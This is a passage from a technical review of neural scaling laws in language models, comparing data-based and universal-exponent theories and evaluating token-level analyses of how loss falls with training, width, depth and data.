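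- If z is below 1, widening the model barely helps until N is a sizeable fraction of d.

Enoch and Dohmatob measured z as 0.935 in WikiText-2, a smaller Wikipedia collection, and 0.944 in the web collection OpenWebText2. Both values are just below 1, outside the range where their theory gives a power law. Their formulas still closely matched the errors of bigram models fitted to these texts, so word frequencies alone do not guarantee a power law in width. A real language model also learns its representations and uses longer contexts, so this result may not apply to it.

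### Why data might contain power laws

The theories above take the power laws in text as given. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, asks where such power laws come from and why they would appear in so many kinds of data, using percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly connected points form clusters.

In Brill's model, every possible input is a point on a many-dimensional grid. Two neighbouring points are connected if the same rule gives the right answer for both. A cluster of connected points is a subtask that a network can learn as a unit, much like a quantum. Brill assumes the connections are random, because the format of the input has no built-in relation to the structure of the task. The outcome depends on the fraction of neighbouring pairs that are connected.

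Near a critical fraction, the data split into clusters of widely varying size. In six or more dimensions, the size of the k-th largest cluster is proportional to 1/k². This corresponds to α = 1 in the quantization model, which gives a data exponent of α/(1+α) = 0.5 if the network can learn each subtask easily enough. Well above the critical fraction, a single giant cluster contains most of the data. The network then improves by approximating one complicated function more finely, and the exponent is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions along which that function varies. For a network that approximates the function with flat pieces, a typical exponent is 4 divided by the number of dimensions. With 100 dimensions, the exponent would be 0.04, so ten times the data would cut the loss by 9%.

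Brill tested the formulas on simulated clusters, and the formulas agreed well with the results across 50 random data sets. But the test used a form of nearest-neighbour prediction, which copies the answer from the most similar known example, and Brill supplied the cluster each example belonged to. Brill also fitted a scale factor for each cluster before comparing the total with the theory. The experiment supports the calculation of how the clusters add up, but it is not evidence that natural text has this structure.

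The model does not require real data to be near the critical fraction. Brill suggests that people choose to train on data near it because there is little to generalise from far below it, and learning is extremely slow far above it. *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson, 2026) presents a later version of the model that sets the fraction to its critical value. The paper uses the resulting data to test methods for finding out what networks have learned, and does not compare the predicted exponents with those of language models.

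The predicted data exponent of 0.5 is higher than the 0.28 and 0.37 from the two Chinchilla fits. Brill takes this as a sign that language models could learn more efficiently from data, but it could equally mean that Brill's model describes text poorly. The model also predicts the same exponent for every data set that has enough dimensions and is near the critical fraction, as long as the subtasks are easy to learn. It therefore traces scaling laws to the structure of data but does not predict the difference between TinyStories and WikiText.

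## The case that exponents are fixed whatever the data

Skill frequencies, correlations between tokens and clusters of subtasks are all properties of the data, so theories built on them expect different data to give different exponents. Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore argue the opposite in *Neural Scaling Universality*. In their view, the data affect only the coefficients of current language models' scaling laws, while generic features of how transformers learn fix the exponents. Their formula has three penalties and a floor:

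L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

Here τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps, because steps with a higher learning rate move the parameters further. The width m is the number of values the network uses to represent each token, ℓ is the number of layers, and L₀ is the irreducible loss. A difficult text may have a larger c_τ than an easy one, but an eightfold increase in training time halves the first penalty for both.

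If every part of a test set follows this formula, so does any weighted average of the parts. Reweighting the test would then change the height of the loss curve but not the exponents. Liu and Gore present this as a hypothesis that needs more evidence. They call it universality, a term from physics for systems that share exponents despite differing in detail.

### Training time and near-ties

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. When the next token is almost certain, the model has to give it a logit far above the others. Training on such peaked distributions therefore keeps increasing the overall size of the logits, β.

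Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, derived how fast the loss falls as β grows. The reason is easiest to see in the later version by Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*. Suppose the model already ranks the options correctly and only β still has to grow. If the best option leads the runner-up by a gap Δ, measured in units of β, the remaining loss on that example shrinks roughly exponentially with βΔ. Only examples with a gap below about 1/β still matter. If the density of gaps near zero is roughly constant, the share of such examples is proportional to 1/β, and so is the loss. The gradient with respect to β is then proportional to 1/β², which gives

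dβ/dτ ∝ 1/β², so β ∝ τ^(1/3) and L ∝ τ^(−1/3)

This is also a mixture of exponentials, because each example's loss decays exponentially in β at a rate set by its gap. The density of these rates at zero is finite and positive, so the average loss falls as 1/β, as in the general result for mixtures. β grows only as the cube root of training time, so the exponent in training time is 1/3.

The exponent therefore still depends on how many near-ties the data contain. If the density of gaps near zero were proportional to Δ instead of constant, the same calculation would give an exponent of 1/2. The argument for a universal 1/3 is that large and varied data should always contain some near-ties. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore found that the density of gaps in Pythia-12B did approach a non-zero value as the gap shrank.

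The law also holds only while β is large but still far below its final value. Liu and colleagues trained a one-layer network to imitate a fixed network. The loss fell almost exponentially when the target distributions were flat, and as a power law with an exponent near 1/3 when they were sharply peaked. The exponent stayed the same when they gave the data a power-law structure, added layers or switched to classifying handwritten digits.

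They first attributed the slow decline in language models' loss to the softmax at the output. But in the Pythia models, the output logits stopped growing partway through training while the loss kept falling at the same rate. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore instead attribute the slow decline to attention, which uses separate softmax functions to set the weight of each earlier token. They trained a 160-million-parameter model to copy another model's logits with a squared-error loss, bypassing the output softmax. The output logits levelled off, some attention logits kept growing, and the loss still had a tail with an exponent near 1/3. The exponent alone could not have shown which softmax was responsible.

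*A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow, 2026) extended the original derivation to include the random noise in each training step. It solved a one-layer model in which late learning comes only from examples close to the boundary between two classes, and the loss still fell as τ^(−1/3), where τ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. If the learning rate falls as one over the square root of the number of steps, the same law makes the loss fall as steps to the power −1/6. An exponent measured in steps or tokens can therefore change with the training recipe while the mechanism stays the same.

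### Width and overlapping features

A language model has to represent tens of thousands of tokens, and many more concepts, with at most a few thousand dimensions. It can give each feature its own direction and let the directions overlap, which is called superposition. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. If these overlaps cause the loss from limited width, that loss should also fall as 1/m.

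Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested this by varying how much features overlapped in a small network that compresses up to 10,240 features into far fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them. With little overlap, the network stored only the most common features, and the loss came from the ones it left out. If the k-th most common feature had a frequency proportional to k^(−z), with z above 1, the width exponent was z − 1, as in a quantization model where each skill takes up one dimension. With strong overlap, the exponent was close to 1 whether frequencies fell with rank exponentially, linearly or as a moderate power.

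Even with strong overlap, the exponent depends on the data when the frequency distribution is steep. It then approaches 2(z − 1), which would be 2 for z = 2. Measured token frequencies have z near 1, well inside the range where the exponent should be 1. However, Enoch and Dohmatob's random-features model gives no power law in width when z is just below 1. Its token representations are random and fixed, whereas the superposition network learns its own, so the prediction depends on how a real model arranges its features.

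In four families of open language models, the fitted width exponent is 0.91 ± 0.04. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats this result as evidence about the models' output stage, but not as proof that superposition controls loss throughout the network. It calls for experiments that change the width or the feature statistics to test whether overlap predicts the change in loss.

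### Depth and averaging

Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the network's representation of the text. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that most layers in language models make small, similar updates. If the layers' errors are independent, averaging over ℓ layers cuts the squared error to 1/ℓ of its original size, as averaging repeated measurements does, but any error that all layers share remains. If the layers instead took small steps along a smooth path, the loss would fall as 1/ℓ³. The measured loss fell roughly as 1/ℓ, although the paper acknowledges that other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

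*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* varied the data directly, using seven distributions that differed in how unequal the strengths of the features were. Its networks received a set of labelled examples and had to average the labels of the two most similar to a new input. With softmax attention, the depth exponent was close to 1 for all seven distributions, and only the coefficients and floors changed. With linear attention, on an easier task, the exponent depended on the data.

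This is direct evidence for a fixed depth exponent, but the main design makes 1/ℓ scaling likely because each layer makes its own prediction from the same unchanged context and the output is their average. Versions closer to a standard transformer showed similar signs of 1/ℓ scaling, but all the experiments used artificial tasks.

### From three penalties to compute

The number of parameters is roughly N = 12m²ℓ. At a fixed N, the sum of the width and depth penalties is smallest when

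m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ)

Width and depth should therefore grow in proportion. N then grows as m³, so both penalties fall as N^(−1/3). Large training runs mostly use fresh text, so the number of tokens D is roughly proportional to τ, and the training penalty falls as D^(−1/3).

With both exponents equal to 1/3, the compute exponent αβ/(α+β) is 1/6. Ten times the compute would cut the reducible loss by 32%, and halving that loss would take 64 times the compute. At the best allocation of compute, limited training accounts for half of the reducible loss, limited width for a third and limited depth for a sixth.

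The best ratio of tokens to parameters is (c_D/c_N)³, where c_D and c_N are the coefficients of D^(−1/3) and N^(−1/3). This ratio doesn't change with scale, which agrees with the advice of Hoffmann and colleagues, but a 10% increase in c_D raises it by a third. Even if the exponents are fixed, better data and architectures can save a great deal of compute by lowering the coefficients.

### How well the exponents fit

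Liu and Gore fitted their formula to the Pythia models, the reconstructed Chinchilla data and 404 measurements from another model family, Farseer. In the main fits, they fixed the exponents and adjusted only the coefficients and floors. As a check, they also let the exponents vary.

| Models | Resource | Predicted exponent | Exponent when free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Training time | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
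| Chinchilla | Data | 0.33 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Chinchilla | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer | Data | 0.33 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
| Farseer | Parameters | 0.33 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The values are close to the predictions, though not always within the stated uncertainties. Farseer's parameter exponent is below 1/3 by about three times its uncertainty. After a thousandfold increase in model size, the remaining size penalty would be about 26% larger with an exponent of 0.30 than with 1/3.

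A fit with fixed exponents also works well within the range of the Chinchilla experiments. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, it predicts a loss of 2.37, the same as the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues. For 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, well beyond that range, it predicts 1.84, between the original Chinchilla formula's 1.79 and the refit's 1.88. A good fit to the existing runs is therefore not enough to show that the exponents are correct or which forecast for larger models is right.

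The choice of data makes the agreement less impressive. Liu and Gore left out the 10 Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 Farseer points with the highest loss, because the formula should hold only for well-trained models. They chose these cutoffs by minimising the standard errors of the fitted constants, which favours data that suit the formula. For Pythia, they dropped the first one or two checkpoints of every model, and left the two smallest models out of the width and depth fits. That left six models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, for fitting three constants, and they accept that this range is too narrow for firm conclusions about width and depth.

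The Pythia time exponent was fitted over a wider range, but each model has its own fitted floor. Kühn and colleagues reproduced the exponents and found that moving either end of the fitting window by a single checkpoint could change them by considerably more than the statistical error of the fit.

Chinchilla's data exponent also depends on the method. It was 0.28 in the original fit, below 1/3, and 0.37 in the refit, above it. Liu and colleagues suggest that 0.28 is low partly because the Chinchilla runs used different learning rates and schedules, so D was not exactly proportional to τ. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov fitted each Chinchilla model size separately and found exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6. The mean was 0.41, excluding two extreme outliers. The exponent may vary with model size, or the fits may be too sensitive to the choice of data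 to show whether it does.

### Power laws without power laws in the data

Barkeshli and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence that a scaling law does not need a power law in the data. They created a random network of 8,192 points, in which every pair had the same chance of being linked, and generated sequences by repeatedly moving from a point to a random neighbour. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point. Neither the frequencies of the points nor the probabilities of the moves followed a power law, but the loss fell as a power of both model size and the amount of data. The best exponential fits had squared errors about 7 times as large as those of the power-law fits for model size, and 24 times as large for the amount of data.

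A program that estimates the probabilities by counting moves has an excess loss proportional to 1/D, because random sampling errors shrink as the number of examples, D, grows. We can therefore expect a power law in data here even without a spread of frequencies.

The exponents themselves fit the fixed-exponent hypothesis less well. The table gives their averages for two-layer transformers that use the same method of scaling learning rates and initial weights with width.

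| Training sequences | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on a random network | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text from a bigram model | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Educational web pages | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The parameter exponent halves from bigram text to web pages. Model depth and vocabulary are the same for both kinds of text, so the parameter count depends on width in the same way. A universal 1/m law would therefore give both the same parameter exponent. The data exponent changes less across the four kinds of text, but all four values are above 1/3.

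The training recipe also mattered. On the same web pages, two-layer models with the standard method of setting learning rates and initial weights had a parameter exponent of 0.35 instead of 0.50, although the context length and batch size also differed. These models are small and shallow, and Barkeshli and colleagues found that nearly all their fits depended on the range of data. The results give reason to doubt that one set of exponents covers every transformer, but larger models could still converge on the same values.

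### Early and late training

Liu and Gore suggest that both kinds of theory may be right at different stages. Early in training, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens and softmax behaves almost linearly, so the exponent depends on the data. They assign to this stage the data exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 predicted from the statistics of text. Later, as the predictions become peaked, the exponent would rise to 1/3.

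Most of the models that Cagnetta and colleagues used to test those predictions were trained on the same text many times. They had little distinct text rather than little training, so they were not at an early stage in the usual sense. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore also criticise the analysis for ignoring the irreducible loss, which could explain the low exponents without any change of regime.

The order of the two stages also needs an explanation. A sum of power laws can only flatten as D grows, so adding a part that falls as D^(−0.17) to one that falls as D^(−1/3) would make the exponent drift down towards 0.17, whereas Liu and Gore propose that it rises. For it to rise, the data-dependent part must run out or begin to fall faster.

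Kühn and colleagues imagine a list of subtasks with Zipf frequencies, where the k-th has a frequency proportional to k^(−ν), and assume that the error on each eventually falls with an exponent of 1/3. While the model keeps meeting new subtasks, the exponent for the total error is the smaller of 1/3 and 1 − 1/ν. If ν is 1.083, that is only 0.077, the same as in the quantization model with α = 0.083, so the exponent of 1/3 that the subtasks share can't be seen in the total error.

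A model with limited capacity can represent only the most frequent subtasks. Once it has trained on all of these enough, the rarer subtasks set a constant floor on its error, and the error above that floor falls with an exponent of 1/3 whatever the value of ν. This could explain the Pythia curves, since each follows one model of fixed size. But if developers increase model size and data together, larger models also learn rarer subtasks. The frequency distribution could then still determine how fast the loss falls from one model to the next, even if the exponent within each training run is 1/3.

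The theories also make different predictions about training on repeated text. Liu and Gore see pretraining as limited mainly by the number of optimisation steps, so once the text is varied enough, repeating it should keep reducing the loss. If pretraining is instead limited by how many correlations can be learned from a finite text, further passes eventually stop helping. Xu and colleagues found that the amount of unique text mattered strongly between 100 and 400 million tokens, but Liu and Gore could reply that this is too little text to be varied enough.

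### Changing the data and nothing else

The most direct test is to train the same models on different kinds of text, with the same tokenizer, batch sizes and learning-rate schedules, and compare the curves of reducible loss. On logarithmic axes, the curves will be parallel if the kind of text affects only the coefficients, but their slopes will differ if it affects the exponents. For two texts with data exponents of 0.14 and 0.19, a hundredfold increase in data cuts the reducible loss by 48% and 58% respectively. With a universal exponent of 1/3, the cut is 78% for both.

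Errors in the fitted floors could create or hide differences of this size. Researchers can avoid this problem by using artificial text whose irreducible loss they can calculate exactly, as they can for a bigram model. They could then change the frequencies or the range of the correlations without estimating a floor from the loss curve.

The test also needs to check that the models have reached the late stage of training. Otherwise, supporters of fixed exponents could dismiss any difference in slope as an effect of early training. According to the theory, the logits of some attention heads should grow as τ^(1/3) in the late stage, which can be checked without relying on the loss. If two texts gave clearly different time exponents while those logits grew as predicted, the claim that the data affect only the coefficients would be wrong.

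## Taking the loss apart token by token

The theories of scaling make different predictions about how the loss on a single token changes as scale grows. In the quantization model, the loss drops when the model learns a skill that the token requires. If near-ties between candidate tokens set the exponent, the loss should shrink very gradually. Researchers can test these predictions on real models by recording the loss on every token in a test set, instead of only the average, and tracking each token's loss across scales.

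### Token losses in the Pythia models

Michaud and colleagues broke the loss down by token in 2023, in the paper that introduced the quantization model. They ran seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens from the test portion of the Pile, the text collection that also supplied the models' training data. The models had from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to and from the network's internal representation. For the six smallest models, the average loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. They excluded the largest model from this estimate because it did not fit the trend.

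Losses close to zero were by far the most common, especially in larger models, but tokens with such losses add almost nothing to the average. Most of the average came from tokens with losses of about 3.5 to 6.9 nats, where the model gave the correct token a probability between 3% and 0.1%. The exponent of 0.083 therefore mostly describes progress on hard tokens.

In the parity experiment, a network had either solved a problem or not, but the Pythia losses were less clear-cut. The loss on some tokens fell abruptly at one model size, but more often it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues call the first kind of token monogenic and the second polygenic, after traits that depend on one gene or on many. If the quantization model is right, a polygenic token draws on several quanta, each of which lowers its loss a little. The researchers acknowledge that a smooth process without quanta might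 be a simpler explanation.

The abrupt improvements are uncertain too, because each model size had only one training run. If a run happens to go well on one token, the improvement can look like a threshold. Averaging over several runs with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data, would show whether the threshold is real.

Michaud and colleagues also measured how the average loss fell during training, and found exponents between 0.037 and 0.06. These are lower than the 0.077 that the quantization model predicts for training steps if the parameter exponent is 0.083. In the parity experiment, the step exponent was higher than predicted.

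### Grouping tokens by gradient

In the quantization model, the exponent depends on the frequencies of the quanta, so Michaud and colleagues tried to measure them. They started from the gradient of the loss on each token, which describes how that loss changes when each parameter changes slightly. If two predictions rely on the same part of the network, their gradients should be similar.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats and compared the gradients of every pair. It then used spectral clustering, a standard method for splitting a table of similarities into groups, to sort the tokens into a chosen number of clusters. It left out tokens that a model could predict by copying an earlier phrase, because these were very common and clustered badly.

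Many of the clusters made sense. In one, the model had to continue a numerical sequence, and the correct number varied. In most clusters, the predicted token was always the same, but it was usually predictable for the same reason each time.

If skill frequencies produce the exponent α of 0.083, the size of the k-th largest cluster should be proportional to k^(−1.083). Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the measured power was −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result agrees with the prediction, but the test is very weak. Even with an uncertainty of 0.2, α could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44, and ten times the parameters could cut the reducible loss by anywhere from 9% to 64%.

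The method showed the same weakness when tested on artificial data. For a network trained on parity problems, the correct power was −1.4, but the method recovered about −1.1. That error of 0.3 is more than three times the exponent the method was supposed to explain.

Clustering also puts each token in only one group, although most tokens appeared to improve at several model sizes. The sample contained only tokens that the smallest model already predicted almost perfectly, so it left out the rarer skills that only larger models learn. Those skills matter most for the loss curve at larger scales.

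### A learning time for every token

In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Pingjie Wang, Peiru Yang and colleagues followed individual tokens through far more training. They did more than 110 training runs on a commercial developer's mixture of Chinese and English text, mathematics, reasoning, books, papers and code. The models had up to 6 billion parameters and were trained on up to 300 billion tokens.

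They fitted the loss on each token i with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

ℓ_i(a) ≈ c_i + Δ_i / (1 + e^(λ_i·(a − τ_i)))

Here a is the position on the scaling axis, such as the number of training steps. For a token that the model learns, the loss falls from a plateau at c_i + Δ_i to a lower plateau at c_i. The learning time τ_i is the value of a at which the loss has fallen halfway, and λ_i controls how abrupt the drop is. The middle 80% of the drop spans a distance of 4.4/λ_i along a. The loss on some tokens rises during training, so the fit also allows rising curves.

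The rate at which this curve falls is a bell-shaped pulse, centred on τ_i and with an area of Δ_i. Averaging the pulses of all tokens gives the rate at which the overall loss falls. Wang and colleagues then made a simplification. They replaced every token's pulse with one shared pulse, g, moved to that token's learning time. With p(τ) as the share of tokens that have learning times near τ, the rate becomes

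−dL/da ≈ ∫ p(τ)·g(a − τ) dτ

If this works, the shape of the loss curve depends mainly on when tokens are learned and only slightly on differences in how they are learned. The team measured the learning-time spectrum p(τ), here counted in tokens, separately on three axes.

| Axis | Models | Training data | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1.5 billion parameters | 300 billion tokens | 1, plus 2 to compare individual tokens |
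| Data | 290 million parameters | 1 to 35 billion tokens | 50 |
| Model size | about 400 million to 6 billion parameters | 10 billion tokens | 60 |

For data and model size, they tuned the training settings at each scale and traced the curve through the best runs. They measured model size by the number of arithmetic operations per token, because some of their models use only part of the network for each token.

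On all three axes, the average loss eventually followed a rough power law. The number of tokens with learning times near τ also fell roughly as a power of τ, and the rate of improvement calculated from p and g closely matched the measured rate. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on a 19-million-parameter model, using four combinations of three data mixtures and two tokenizers. The calculation explained 95.5% to 98.8% of the variance in the measured rate.

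The shared pulse has the same width at every learning time, whereas in the earlier general result for mixtures, later improvements took proportionally longer. This difference does not affect the exponent. When a is much larger than the pulse's width, the integral is close to p(a) times the pulse's area. If p(τ) is proportional to τ^(−1−α), the reducible loss falls as a^(−α). With α = 0.3, the pulse's width changes the rate by only 1.5% once a is ten times the pulse's standard deviation.

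Counting tokens instead of loss could give the wrong exponent if late drops differed in size from early ones. If the typical drop grew as τ^δ, the loss exponent would be α − δ. Wang and colleagues found similar pulses at early and late learning times in ordinary text, so this correction is probably small within the range they measured.

### Which tokens come late

Models learned common tokens earlier on average than rare ones, as theories based on skill frequencies predict. They learned tokens that require a long context later, as the theory based on correlations between tokens predicts. Wang and colleagues measured how much context a token requires by finding the shortest context that gave 90% of the performance possible with the full context. The average learning time kept rising with this length, even beyond 256 tokens. These results don't show which theory is right, because Wang and colleagues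 examined the two relationships separately, and rare tokens may also tend to need more context.

On average, tokens in books, papers and general web pages were learned earliest, followed by mathematics and factual knowledge, and then by question answering, reasoning and code. The size and sharpness of the drops in loss varied much less. In each of seven kinds of data, the median size was within 5% of the overall median, and the median sharpness was within 16%. Code had the largest and sharpest drops.

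The loss on the same token dropped at about the same time, and along a similar curve, in three runs with different random seeds. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with representative tokens, but they also cite *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2024), which found that individual tokens' curves are reproducible between runs. This agreement implies that the timing doesn't depend mainly on noise in training.

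Models of different sizes also seem to learn in a similar order. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2023) examined OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters at many stages of training. When two models had reached the same average loss, mostly the same tokens were improving fastest in both.

Wang and colleagues tested the order more directly with artificial arithmetic problems. They trained one model on an equal mix of ten difficulty levels and another on mostly easy problems. Of 10,000 test problems, 5,955 had learning times within the observed range in both runs. The two models learned these problems in similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.87, though the agreement was weaker for problems learned late.

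### How much the reconstruction proves

Abrupt improvements can add up to any falling loss curve, so a close match between the calculated and measured rates does not explain why the loss follows a power law. In the arithmetic experiment where all difficulty levels were equally common, the loss fell in nearly a straight line on linear axes, and the reconstruction still worked.

The findings about individual tokens are more informative because they could have turned out differently. Wang and colleagues found learning times spread across the whole range, with a long tail of late ones. If most tokens had started to improve early and continued slowly throughout training, learning times would have been concentrated near the start, and late progress would have come from tokens the model had already partly learned.

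Narrow pulses would also be hard to reconcile with the softmax explanation for a fixed exponent of 1/3, which Yizhou Liu restates in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* (2026). In the simplified derivation, the logits grow as the cube root of training time, so the remaining loss on an example with learning time τ is proportional to

e^(−(t/τ)^(1/3))

after training time t. It takes a roughly 10,000-fold increase in training time for this to fall from 90% to 10% of its initial value. If most of the late improvement in real models comes from tokens that drop within a small part of a training run, this mechanism cannot be the main source of the power law. It could still act on tokens for which the model already ranks the options correctly and only has to become more confident.

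The evidence that pulses have the same shape is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues report that the average pulse in every kind of data has a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the overall average, where 1 means an identical shape. But a pulse derived from a sigmoid is always a single symmetric bell, and such bells are already similar. Two normal distributions with the same centre and widths that differ by 20% have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Averaging can also hide variation, because two domains with the same mix of abrupt and gradual tokens would have the same average pulse.

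Changing the difficulty of the data provides evidence that does not depend on a good fit. The arithmetic problems were expressions with one to ten operations, evaluated modulo 23, and longer expressions took longer to learn. By varying the mix of lengths, Wang and colleagues could change the spread of learning times while keeping the network and training settings the same. With equal proportions of each length, the loss had no clear power-law phase, unlike the loss on ordinary text. This supports the idea that the mix of difficulties shapes the curve. But the experiment does not separate the effects of training and evaluation weights, because the test set in each version had the same mix as the training data.

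### One drop or several

The Pythia study found that most tokens improve at several model sizes, whereas Wang and colleagues describe one main drop per token. Part of the disagreement comes from fitting a sigmoid, which has only one drop and so gives each token a single learning time, even if its loss drops more than once. If the loss on a token fell by 1 nat early in training and by 2 nats much later, the fit would probably place the learning time near the second drop and miss a third of the improvement.

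The Pythia models also cover a wider range of scales, a factor of about 340 in size, compared with a factor of 12 in operations per token in the model-size experiment of Wang and colleagues. The loss on a token could drop three separate times over the wider range, with only one of those drops falling within the narrower one.

The exponent depends only on the total size of the drops in loss at each scale, whether they occur on one token or several. This distinction matters more for identifying quanta, because a single learning time cannot describe a token that depends on several skills.

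*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* (2026) conflicts more seriously with Wang and colleagues, who reject the idea that individual tokens follow power laws. The 2026 study recorded the losses of individual tokens for OLMo-2, an openly available language model, at several amounts of training data. Individual curves were often noisy and had no obvious common form, but power laws fit a substantial fraction of them well. The average followed a clean power law only when it included many tokens.

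A sigmoid and a power law can both fit the same falling curve if it is noisy enough. A fair comparison would fit both formulas to the early checkpoints for the same tokens and test which better predicts the later ones. Other researchers could do this, because Wang and colleagues have published their code and the losses for a million tokens. The example curves in their paper are less useful for this comparison because they chose tokens with a particularly clear signal.

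### Transitions inside a smooth curve

A smooth curve for one token may itself be an average of several changes inside the network. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looks for such changes with a method called POLCA. Training moves a network's parameters in many directions at once. POLCA estimates how much of the change in a token's loss comes from movement in each of a chosen set of directions. Each estimate is mainly the slope of the token's loss along that direction times the distance moved, with a correction for curvature.

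The researchers chose directions in which the average loss had the highest curvature, and added new ones as training went on. They summed the estimated changes in loss over time to get a separate curve for each token and direction. They then grouped tokens with similar curves, since those tokens may depend on the same skill.

They first tested the method on a model with three layers and 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the answer digits by their ordinary loss curves largely separated them by position, such as tens or hundreds. It did not isolate the digits that required carrying a 1 from the previous column, which made up at most 51% of any group. POLCA produced one group in which 97% of the digits required a carry. The method used no information about carrying, so this is good evidence that it can find a real skill hidden within ordinary loss curves.

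Kangaslahti and colleagues then trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Some of the groups matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Their loss changed suddenly along one direction while their total loss declined smoothly. Two groups of similar noun phrases diverged along the same direction, with one improving while the other got worse.

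These results fit the view that a token can depend on several skills, but they don't show that models learn everything in abrupt steps. In the addition experiment, 35.5% of the POLCA groups had a "hidden breakthrough" after the average loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves. The study places a breakthrough where a curve's improvement speeds up most. Even a gradual curve has such a point, so the percentage measures how late changes happen more than how abrupt they are.

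The choice of directions also affects the result, and Kangaslahti and colleagues consider the best choice an open question. For each direction, they discarded the tokens whose loss rose along it, about half of the tokens on average. The calculations take a lot of compute and require frequent checkpoints, so it is unclear whether the same pattern holds in models with billions of parameters.

### Training on what comes next

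Learning times can also help developers choose training data. Wang and colleagues trained a 290-million-parameter reference model and estimated learning times for a billion candidate tokens. They scored each passage by the share of its tokens that the reference model learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then continued training from step 2,000 with more of the highest-scoring passages and fewer of the lowest-scoring ones. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

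This shows that the estimated learning times contain useful information, but the gain may not depend on abrupt learning. In a second experiment, the team fitted a power law to the loss on each passage and favoured passages with the largest predicted improvement. A model trained this way on 5 billion tokens reached the same loss about 1.12 times as fast. The average loss over a passage's many tokens can follow a power law even if the individual tokens improve in steps. But any method that predicts which text will improve next might give a similar gain.

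The second speed-up settled at a nearly constant factor, which shifts the loss curve along the training axis but leaves its exponent unchanged. If the exponent for training steps is 0.1, training 1.12 times as fast lowers the reducible loss by only about 1% for the same number of steps.

The gains were much larger on the arithmetic problems. Wang and colleagues resumed training a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through a run of 400,000 steps. Each time, they shifted 10 percentage points of the training mixture from problems the reference model had learned very early to a narrow group it would learn soon. The model reached a target loss 2.3, 3.4 and 5.6 times as fast, respectively. Arithmetic problems with a particular learning time are easy to select because each has only one scored answer, whereas an ordinary passage mixes tokens the model learned long ago with others it will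 not learn for some time.

Increasing these problems' share of the training mixture made the drops in loss come earlier but not noticeably steeper. Learning times therefore depend on how heavily the mixture weights each kind of text, as well as on the text itself. A spectrum of learning times measured with one mixture may be wrong for another, even if the order of learning stays roughly the same.

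Wang and colleagues also replaced the answers in 5% of the training examples with wrong ones. When the reference model had never learned those problems, the loss over the next 10,000 steps hardly changed. When they were problems it had learned early, the model forgot some of what it knew. Its loss rose, then fell at about the same rate as before. At a given stage, the rate of progress depended mainly on examples that the model was ready to learn.

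### Beyond the observed range

A learning-time spectrum includes only tokens that the model learned during the experiment. A token that still has a high loss at the end might improve with more training, or it might be unpredictable, like a digit in a stranger's phone number, and contribute to the irreducible loss. Extending the power law to larger scales therefore requires an assumption about tokens whose learning times nobody has measured.

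The exponent determines how much of the loss this assumption covers. Suppose the spectrum follows a power law from 1 billion training tokens onwards and the experiment ends at 300 billion. Tokens that the model has not learned would still account for 18% of the original reducible loss if α = 0.3, and 62% if α = 0.083.

The spectrum is also least certain near the end of the observed range, where a forecast has to begin. If a token's loss has only started to fall, the data do not show how far it will drop, and sigmoids with very different learning times can fit the same points. In the arithmetic experiments, the order of learning was also less consistent for problems learned late.

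A spectrum from a small model may not apply to a large one either. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* reports that larger models reach a lower loss before the abrupt slowdown early in training, and that their loss then falls more steeply on logarithmic axes. If the improvement consists of narrow drops, the steeper slope means that learning times are distributed differently in larger models.

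The loss curve for an individual token would show little sign of a later improvement. In the fitted sigmoid, only about 1% of the drop has happened 4.4/λ before the learning time, which would be hard to detect in a noisy curve. One could test whether the spectrum helps with forecasting by estimating it from the first part of a training run and predicting the loss in the rest. The prediction would have to be more accurate than that of a power law fitted to the average loss over the same early period.

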